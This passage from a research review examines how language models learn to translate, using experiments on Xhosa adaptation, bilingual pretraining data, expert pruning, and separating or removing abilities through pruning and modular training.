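To test the third prediction, Brinton's team trained two versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and TinyAya-3B on Xhosa, a South African language. They trained one version on unaligned text, which was 80% Xhosa and 20% English, French and German, and the other on Xhosa–English sentence pairs in both directions. They used 100 million tokens for each version and updated only a small set of added weights. The table gives BLEU scores.

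| Direction | Model | Before training | Unaligned text | Translated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa–English | Llama | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| | TinyAya | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English–Xhosa | Llama | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| | TinyAya | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| French–English | Llama | 43.27 | 42.28 | 38.87 |
| | TinyAya | 40.70 | 40.26 | 38.11 |

Training on unaligned text improved Llama's translation from Xhosa into English 99% as much as training on translated pairs did, and TinyAya's 73% as much. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the models became much better at translating even though this training included no translations. It also fits the work of Gurgurov and colleagues, who improved translation by training language-specific neurons on ordinary web text.

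The translated pairs were a fairly weak baseline, however. Training on them cut Llama's French–English score by 4.4 points, perhaps because this version's training data included no French or German text to maintain its ability in those languages. In a similar experiment with Thai, translated pairs lowered Llama's English–Thai score from 15.2 to 10.3, while unaligned text left it unchanged. Better data or training settings might give translated pairs a clear advantage.

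Some of the improvement may also have had little to do with learning Xhosa. When the team adapted Llama to German using unaligned text, the model's Xhosa–English score rose from 16.84 to 19.13. The same procedure with Thai had no such effect.

The evidence is weaker for translation into Xhosa. Unaligned Xhosa text should teach a model to write Xhosa, but it gave Llama only 38% of the English–Xhosa improvement that translated pairs did. TinyAya did slightly better with unaligned text. All of these scores are below 5 BLEU, so neither method produced a useful translator into Xhosa. The evidence mainly suggests that a model that already translates into English can learn to translate from another language by learning to read it better.

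### Translations hidden in the pretraining data

Llama could translate before it saw the extra Xhosa text, and it may have learned this from translations in its pretraining data. PaLM's developers did not deliberately include translations, but Briakou and colleagues found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in its data, contained in only 0.34% of the training texts.

Researchers trained language models with and without texts containing translations. They then tested translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt. Removing those texts lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's average score from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models may therefore depend less on seeing translations, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

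Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a more detailed version of this experiment. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on equal amounts of English and either German, Spanish or French. They removed every document they could identify as bilingual, about 2% of the total. In some runs they put back either the parallel documents, which contain translations, or the code-switching ones, which mix languages without translating. XQuAD here tests question answering across languages, and HellaSwag is in English.

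| Pretraining text | Translation (BLEU) | XQuAD | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 | 30.4 | 39.1 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5 | 39.4 |
| Parallel documents put back | 20.2 | 31.7 | 39.6 |
| Code-switching documents put back | 12.4 | 29.5 | 39.6 |

Models trained without bilingual documents did about as well on tests in each language, but their BLEU scores for translation were less than half as high. Parallel documents accounted for most of this difference, although they made up about 0.3% of the original text. At this scale, being able to read and write two languages is not enough to translate well between them.

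Part of the problem was that, when asked to translate into German, the model trained without bilingual documents wrote German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Even when it did write German, it scored 7.7 BLEU, compared with 17.4 for the other model. Its translations kept the gist but lost details, leaving out "immediately" in one sentence and turning "kids" into *Familie* ("family") in another.

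Shao and colleagues found that a model trained without bilingual documents could still match whole sentences across languages by meaning, but that translations in the training data helped it match individual words. They measured how often a sentence's internal vector was closest to that of its translation. In the middle of the network, this happened 92.5% of the time without bilingual documents and 93.7% with them. For single words, the figures were 55.1% and 68.7%.

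In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) also found that shared representations can develop without deliberately added translations. They trained four English–Finnish models on text containing 0% to 5% translated pairs. By most measures, all four developed similar shared representations in the middle layers, though the pairs may have sped up the process early on. Some translations may have remained in the ordinary web text, and Leino and Tiedemann did not test how well the models translated. Together with Shao's results, this suggests that a shared space of meaning develops fairly easily but does not guarantee good translation.

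### Placing a text next to its translation

How translations appear in the training data also affects how well a model translates. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, trained 1.1-billion-parameter models mostly on English, with some Indonesian and Chinese. Two of the models were trained on the same sentences, but only one had each sentence placed next to its translation. With five examples in the prompt, the model with adjacent translations scored 31.8 BLEU for English–Indonesian and the other scored 3.3. Saving the translated pairs for the end of training raised the score to 41.5, while putting them at the beginning gave 25.4.

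These models were trained on little Indonesian or Chinese, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model fluent in both languages would need adjacent translations. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used far more text in the second language. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English web pages and machine translations of them into French. They trained one model on all the pages as separate documents. They trained another on pages joined to their translations for the first 100 billion tokens, then on separate documents for the last 20 billion.

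The second model scored 34.0 BLEU and the first 19.3, although they averaged 47.8% and 47.7% respectively on tests of language understanding. With Swahili, the order of training made an even bigger difference. Models that saw joined documents first scored 13.2 BLEU and those that saw them last scored 1.5, although both averaged 50.1% on language understanding.

These results limit what one can infer from the close relationship between GlobalMMLU and BLEU scores. A trained model translates well in the languages it handles well generally, but two models with the same general competence in a pair of languages can differ greatly in how well they translate between those languages.

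Some of this difference probably comes from recognising or carrying out the request, especially for a model that scores 1.5 BLEU. Huang and colleagues also measured how much the source text helped each model predict a given French or English translation, which does not require the model to produce one itself. After they subtracted the effect of an unrelated text, the source raised the average log probability per token by 0.72 to 0.87 for the model trained on separate documents, and by 1.00 to 1.32 for models that had seen joined documents. Joined documents therefore improved the use of the source, but a model trained without them already had much of that ability.

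Qorib and colleagues also report that models trained to translate in one direction could not translate in the other. This fits poorly with a strong version of the interlingua hypothesis, since learning to connect two languages through shared features should help in both directions. But when Martin and colleagues trained their pruned gpt-oss-20b to translate out of English, its translation into English also improved. That model had already learned to translate both ways, so the training may only have restored an existing ability.

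Translations between some languages may teach a model how to translate in general, after which it can add another language from ordinary text. This would reconcile the pretraining results with the Xhosa experiment. One could test it by training a model from scratch on English, French and Swahili, with translations only between English and French. If the model could also translate from Swahili into English, that would strongly support a general mechanism built on shared features.

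### When translation appears during training

If translation relies on more basic language skills, those skills should develop first. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the pretraining of models from four families. Models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, even across families, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to text such as capitalisation, then changes to word forms such as "run" to "running". Word translation came later, along with other tasks that require knowledge.

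Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, followed the early stages more closely. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages without deliberately including translations, and saved the model every 185 million tokens. By 9.5 billion tokens, it could repeat a word 94% of the time and score above 90% on grammar tests in six European languages. At around 11 billion tokens, it first translated words that shared no tokens with their translations. Before then, it often copied the source word or one of the examples.

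This order is compatible with reuse, but dedicated translation machinery could also develop late. To test this, Körner's team combined the bottom ten and top eight layers of the final model with the six middle layers of an earlier version. When the middle layers came from 18.8 billion tokens into training, about halfway through, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy on word translation. The middle layers were therefore largely ready before the complete model could make full use of them.

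The top layers also seem to have been ready early. Combining the final bottom and middle layers with earlier top layers worked about as well for the first half of training. The bottom layers, which read the input, apparently limited translation. This supports a division into reading, shared processing and writing. However, the final model translated only 32% of the words correctly, and the result may not hold for sentences.

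### Exclusive parameters and small shared subsets

The evidence for reuse counts most strongly against the claim that one subset of parameters handles all of translation and nothing else. If a model had separate parameters for reading Xhosa when translating, training on unaligned Xhosa text should not have improved its translations almost as much as training on translated pairs did. Ablating the top translation heads also should not have worsened performance on multiple-choice questions if those heads served only translation.

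None of this rules out a small subset of parameters that is sufficient for translation but also used for other tasks. Martin and colleagues' pruning may have kept such a subset. Brinton and colleagues did not measure how many parameters reading and writing need.

Models could also have a small component used only for translation. Brinton and colleagues write that "translation-specific mechanisms not based on interlingua are also likely to exist", and cite evidence from Todd and colleagues of components selective for word translation. Brinton and colleagues claim only that the shared features account for a large part of how models translate.

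The parallel documents in Shao's experiment may have helped build a component specific to translation, since they greatly improved translation and did little for most other tasks. Alternatively, they may have made the shared representations of words more precise in a way the other tests were too coarse to detect. Looking for token alignment heads in Shao's models could help decide between these explanations. If the heads appeared only in the models trained on parallel documents, and disabling them harmed only translation, that would be good evidence for the first.

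## What the answer implies for general-purpose models

Building a smaller translator requires only a subset of a model's parameters that is sufficient for translation, but deleting an ability while keeping the rest requires a subset that only that ability uses. There is much less evidence that subsets of the second kind exist.

### Extracting a translator

A phone user has reason to care whether another model of the same size would translate better, but not whether the retained experts could also do mathematics. Martin and colleagues compared their pruned and tuned versions of gpt-oss-20b with two purpose-built translators, the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 and TranslateGemma-4B, which its developers adapted from a general-purpose model. The xCOMET scores are averages for translation between English and German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin.

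| Model | Parameters | FLORES, from English | FLORES, into English | FLORES, average | WMT24++, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, intact | 20.9 billion | .926 | .958 | .942 | .830 |
| 75% of experts removed, tuned | 6.6 billion | .869 | .936 | .902 | .789 |
| 87.5% of experts removed, tuned | 4.2 billion | .812 | .930 | .871 | .747 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 4.3 billion | .933 | .958 | .945 | .852 |
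| NLLB-200 | 3.3 billion | .882 | .954 | .918 | .784 |

TranslateGemma is well ahead of the pruned model of about the same size, mainly because the pruned model is much worse at translating out of English. NLLB-200 also beats the 4.2-billion-parameter pruned model, with fewer parameters. Martin and colleagues describe their pruned models as competitive with both translators, but this is fair only when the larger versions are compared with NLLB-200. The 6.6-billion-parameter version is twice the size of NLLB-200 and scores 0.005 higher on WMT24++ and 0.016 lower on FLORES.

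TranslateGemma scores slightly higher than the unpruned gpt-oss-20b, which is nearly five times its size. So even if pruning had done no damage, it could not have made gpt-oss-20b a better translator than TranslateGemma.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to pruning, because Martin's team tuned its models on only 10,000 examples, while TranslateGemma was trained on translation at a large scale. The team suggests combining expert pruning with training at that scale, which seems the best chance of closing the gap. TranslateGemma also began as a general-purpose model, so its success doesn't support training a translator from scratch.

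Cutting down a large model still makes sense when it translates a particular language or kind of text much better than any purpose-built system, or when there is too little data to train one. Expert pruning mainly saves memory, since it does not reduce the computation per token.

### Pruning compared with training a small model

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) compared several ways of making a specialist model. For language models, the narrow task was predicting the next token in Python files. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B by deleting 50–95% of its MLP neurons and 50–90% of the dimensions in the vectors that pass between layers, then trained it further on Python to recover lost performance. As alternatives, they trained new models of nine sizes from scratch and trained others to imitate the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B.

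Pruning needed much less data than either alternative to reach the same loss at the same model size. The team calls this result tentative because they did not optimise the training settings for each model. The comparison also excludes the original training of Llama, so it is relevant only to someone who already has a general model.

A smaller experiment on recognising handwritten digits had a similar outcome. It started with a network that had two layers of 1,200 neurons and was 98.7% accurate, and aimed for 97% accuracy on even digits alone. Pruning needed fewer training examples than the other methods. It could also shrink the network below 25 neurons, where the other methods did not reliably reach the target.

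Michaud and colleagues deleted half of Llama's neurons and a fifth of its vector dimensions. Surprisingly, which ones they deleted made little difference after tuning. After 5,365 steps, the version missing carefully chosen components returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and a version missing the same number of randomly chosen components reached 1.301. The careful choice had helped only before tuning. The researchers infer that Llama has no separate set of "Python" neurons, or at least none that their ranking could find.

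That qualification matters because their ranking of the dimensions was little better than random. They estimated each component's effect from the gradient of the loss instead of deleting the component and measuring the change. For neurons, the estimates correlated at 0.80 with the true effects (both on a log scale), but for vector dimensions the correlation was only 0.05. Even so, the result makes the lack of a random control for Martin and colleagues' tuned models a more serious problem.

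### Whether a specialist needs broad training

If training on translation alone could never produce a good translator, a general model would be an unavoidable first step. Michaud and colleagues show that this can happen with a synthetic task. The parity of a string of zeros and ones is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. Their networks received 64 such bits, plus four control bits that indicated which of the 64 to count. Each of four simple skills was to find the parity of its own group of four bits. The composite skill was to find the parity of all 16:

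y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) mod 2 = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) mod 2

Here p₁ to p₄ are the parities of the four groups. If the groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, their parities are 1, 0, 1 and 0. These add up to 2, which is even, so the answer is 0. This is correct because the total number of ones, 10, is also even.

When the training data included the simple skills, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite skill within two billion examples, and those that succeeded typically needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 learned it from data that contained only the composite skill. The networks probably learn the four small parities first and then combine them, which is far easier than discovering a 16-bit pattern directly. Networks with a single hidden layer, which have less room to build one step on another, succeeded 19 times out of 40 and learned more slowly.

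Michaud's team admits that the task is contrived, and points out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Translation does not seem to need such breadth either, at least not as strictly as the parity task does. NLLB-200 learned from translation data and scores .918 on FLORES. One reason may be that translation data includes easy cases, such as names to copy, common words and short sentences. The networks trained only on the composite parity task had nothing easier to start with.

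The weaker claim that broad training makes a translator better, or cheaper to train, is more plausible. TranslateGemma's lead over NLLB-200 is consistent with this, but the two models also differ in size, design and data. Even if broad training helps, most of the benefit may come from ordinary text in many languages, as the Xhosa experiment by Brinton and colleagues suggests, and little from Python or chemistry. One could test this by pretraining two models on equal amounts of text, one without code or mathematics, and then giving both the same translation training.

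### Protecting an ability or removing it

Knowing which parameters are necessary for translation helps someone compress a model for another purpose without losing its ability to translate. When Rasymas and Kvedaras used English text to choose experts, they badly damaged the model's Lithuanian. Exempting the translation heads from pruning would make the compressed model only slightly larger, because they are a small part of the model, but it would not be enough, because translation also needs many of the MLP parameters.

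Training a few components can improve translation without relying on any of the three kinds of subset, since training random heads also improved translation and left general knowledge intact.

Removing an ability without harming others does require an exclusive subset. Few people want a model that cannot translate, but many developers would like to remove dangerous abilities, and the same problem arises. Michaud and colleagues studied it with networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity skills. They measured the importance of each neuron g for the composite skill they wanted to keep:

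s(g) = |average loss with g removed − average loss with g intact|

They then pruned as many of the least important neurons as they could while still being able to restore that skill to 98% accuracy with a little training. Often, a little training could also partly restore the skill they had meant to remove. Some neurons mattered for both families. The amount of entanglement varied with the network's random starting values, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill completely. Two abilities may therefore be separable in one trained model but not in another with the same design and data, which is a reason to be cautious about results from a single language model.

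The team could separate the skills by training the network further on the skill it wanted to keep, with a group-lasso penalty added to the loss:

R = Σ √(sum of the squared weights of neuron g), added up over all neurons g

The penalty is lower when the weights are concentrated in fewer neurons. If one neuron has weights of 3 and 4 and another has only zeros, the penalty is 5. Spreading the same total of squared weights equally over both neurons raises it to about 7.1. After 10,000 steps, the team could prune more neurons than before and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The extra training changed the network and gave it no reason to preserve the unwanted skill, so this result does not show that the two skills were already separate.

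The penalty was less useful in Llama-3.2-1B. It made pruning less damaging but slightly worsened the model's predictions, and ordinary pruning followed by tuning was more efficient. Michaud's team tested its pruned language models only on Python, so it is unclear whether they lost their other abilities.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove an ability directly, without retraining. They scored each neuron by comparing its activity on text they wanted the model to forget with its activity on text they wanted it to retain:

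score(n) = average |activation| on the forget text / (average |activation| on the retain text + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on general text scores about 3, while one that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1. The first neuron ranks higher, although the second is more active on code. Routing mass, by contrast, depends only on how the model uses an expert for translation, so it can't distinguish an expert used specifically for translation from one used for everything.

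The researchers deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because backup components can take over from deleted ones. In OPT-6.7B, a dense model from Meta, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. With the loss on general text limited to 5%, they could reduce accuracy on code by about 35%. So the neurons that code depends on are partly specialised, but far from exclusive to code.

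The method separated code from general text more easily than it separated Python from other programming languages. Its selectivity also depended on which components were pruned. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text was 59.6 points when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP neurons, and 28.4 points when they pruned individual neurons within the attention heads. Deleting entire heads, as most studies of translation do, was less selective than either. In Pythia-1.4B, however, pruning MLP neurons and pruning attention neurons gave almost the same result.

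Pochinkov and Schoots did not test how quickly the models could relearn to code. Next-token accuracy on general text is also a crude measure of a model's other abilities. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) says the effect of pruning-based unlearning on overall capabilities is unknown.

The same score would be a good test of whether any neurons are used only for translation. The forget text would be German–English translations, and the retain text would be ordinary German and English prose. If translation relies on the same neurons as reading and writing, most neurons should score about 1, and pruning the highest-scoring ones should either have little effect on translation or harm both translation and ordinary reading and writing.

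### Building separability in during training

Developers can try to create separate abilities during training instead of looking for them in a finished model. In the experiment closest to translation, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units for Spanish. Spanish text could change only these reserved parts and the shared word vectors. For a quarter of the English text, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to write English without them.

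Setting the reserved units to zero after training made the model almost as bad at predicting Spanish as one that had never seen any. Its English got slightly worse, falling to about the level that a model trained on nearly pure English had reached after 80% of its training. The method also worked when some of the Spanish had no label. In one run, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000.

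Shilov and colleagues show that training can confine a language to a small set of parameters used almost only for that language. Deleting the parameters for Spanish would presumably also stop a model translating into or out of Spanish, but the researchers did not test translation. Confining translation itself would be harder because it shares so much with other uses of the same languages.

They also removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, which reduced its general performance by about as much as training with 5% less compute would have. The model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, the same number as a model trained on text with biology and related subjects filtered out. A model that had learned biology normally and then been put through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 50 steps.

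In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several abilities and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small MLP module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on each subject always trained that subject's module, but trained the shared parameters only some of the time. Switching off a module worked nearly as well as training a separate model without text on that subject.

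Switching off a topic's module leaves a model with some ability to predict text on that topic. In a test with children's stories, a model with one topic's module switched off predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. A model that had never seen the topic reached 65%, because general knowledge of English helps considerably in predicting any story. Roland and colleagues caution that clean separation may be impossible when the target ability overlaps heavily with abilities worth keeping, as translation seems to.

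So far, this kind of training has been tested only on fairly small models. According to *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the largest experiments used models with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for fine-tuning.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tried to make experts easier to separate. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public web text and kept it fixed while they separately trained seven additional experts on datasets such as news, mathematics and code. They then combined the original model and the experts into one mixture-of-experts model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

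This guarantees that the news dataset no longer influences the model, but it doesn't remove the ability to write news. The original model already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full combination. The added experts helped much more with mathematics, raising the score from 8.2 to 48.5. Separate training scored moderately lower than joint training on the same data. In a smaller version with four experts, the average score was 47.8, while a jointly trained model scored 51.5 with the same data and about twice the compute. With the same compute, the jointly trained model scored 46.3.

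*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained a model without having to define the subjects in advance. The model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which eight run for each token. During training, all the tokens in a document had to use the same limited pool of experts, chosen for having the highest average router probability over that document. The pool size varied at random so that the model would work with subsets of different sizes. Because a document usually stays on one subject, experts for related subjects tended to group together.

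To test the model, Wang and colleagues chose a subset of experts for each subject in a test of general knowledge and removed the rest:

| Experts kept | Accuracy lost, EMO | Accuracy lost, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

With all its experts, EMO performed about as well as the standard model, though slightly worse on some tests. Its experts specialised in subjects such as health or politics, while the standard model's specialised in kinds of word, such as prepositions. A version trained ordinarily on a trillion tokens, and then with the document rule on 50 billion more, was less effective. With 16 experts per layer, it scored 35.4 on general knowledge, compared with 39.9 for EMO.

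EMO therefore makes small sufficient subsets much easier to find. The results do not show that these subsets are exclusive, because Wang and colleagues suggest switching off unwanted subjects but do not test it. The averages also leave out a category of miscellaneous questions, on which an earlier version's subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch. It is also unclear whether the method would help with translation. Most documents are in a single language, so the rule might separate French experts from English ones, and translating between the two languages would then need both groups.

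### How far translation is a guide to other abilities

Translation may be unusually easy to extract if, as Martin and colleagues argue, it depends mainly on the text in the prompt. A model can translate a sentence that gives the date of a treaty without having stored that date. It does need some stored facts, such as the local name of a medicine or the official title of a film, but far fewer than for answering questions from memory. Kurz and colleagues' pruned Llama 3 lost more than half of its score on such questions.

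If this reasoning is right, success with translation is little reason to expect that one could extract a good small medical or legal model from a general one. The evidence is mixed, however, because models have also retained coding, mathematics and general knowledge after researchers removed half of their experts, if those experts were well chosen. Translation is therefore not obviously special at that level of pruning. No study has pruned one model to the same extent for translation and for factual recall.

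Translation is probably easier to extract from a model than specialist knowledge, because it needs fewer stored facts, but harder to remove, because other tasks need most of what it uses. When Roland and colleagues switched off a subject's module, the damage was concentrated on a small number of words specific to that subject. Specialist knowledge can apparently be separated from the general ability to read and write, at least with the right training. Translation, however, uses that general ability for almost every word.

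Michaud and colleagues ask more broadly whether a general model is a large collection of task-specific mechanisms or something closer to a single algorithm. It should be possible to extract strong specialists from a collection, but perhaps not from a single algorithm. Translation can't settle this question, because a model that kept only general reading and writing skills could still translate. A more informative experiment would prune one model for three tasks: translating, answering questions about a passage in the prompt, and answering the same questions without the passage. If only the last task failed early, the explanation based on stored facts would be much more convincing.
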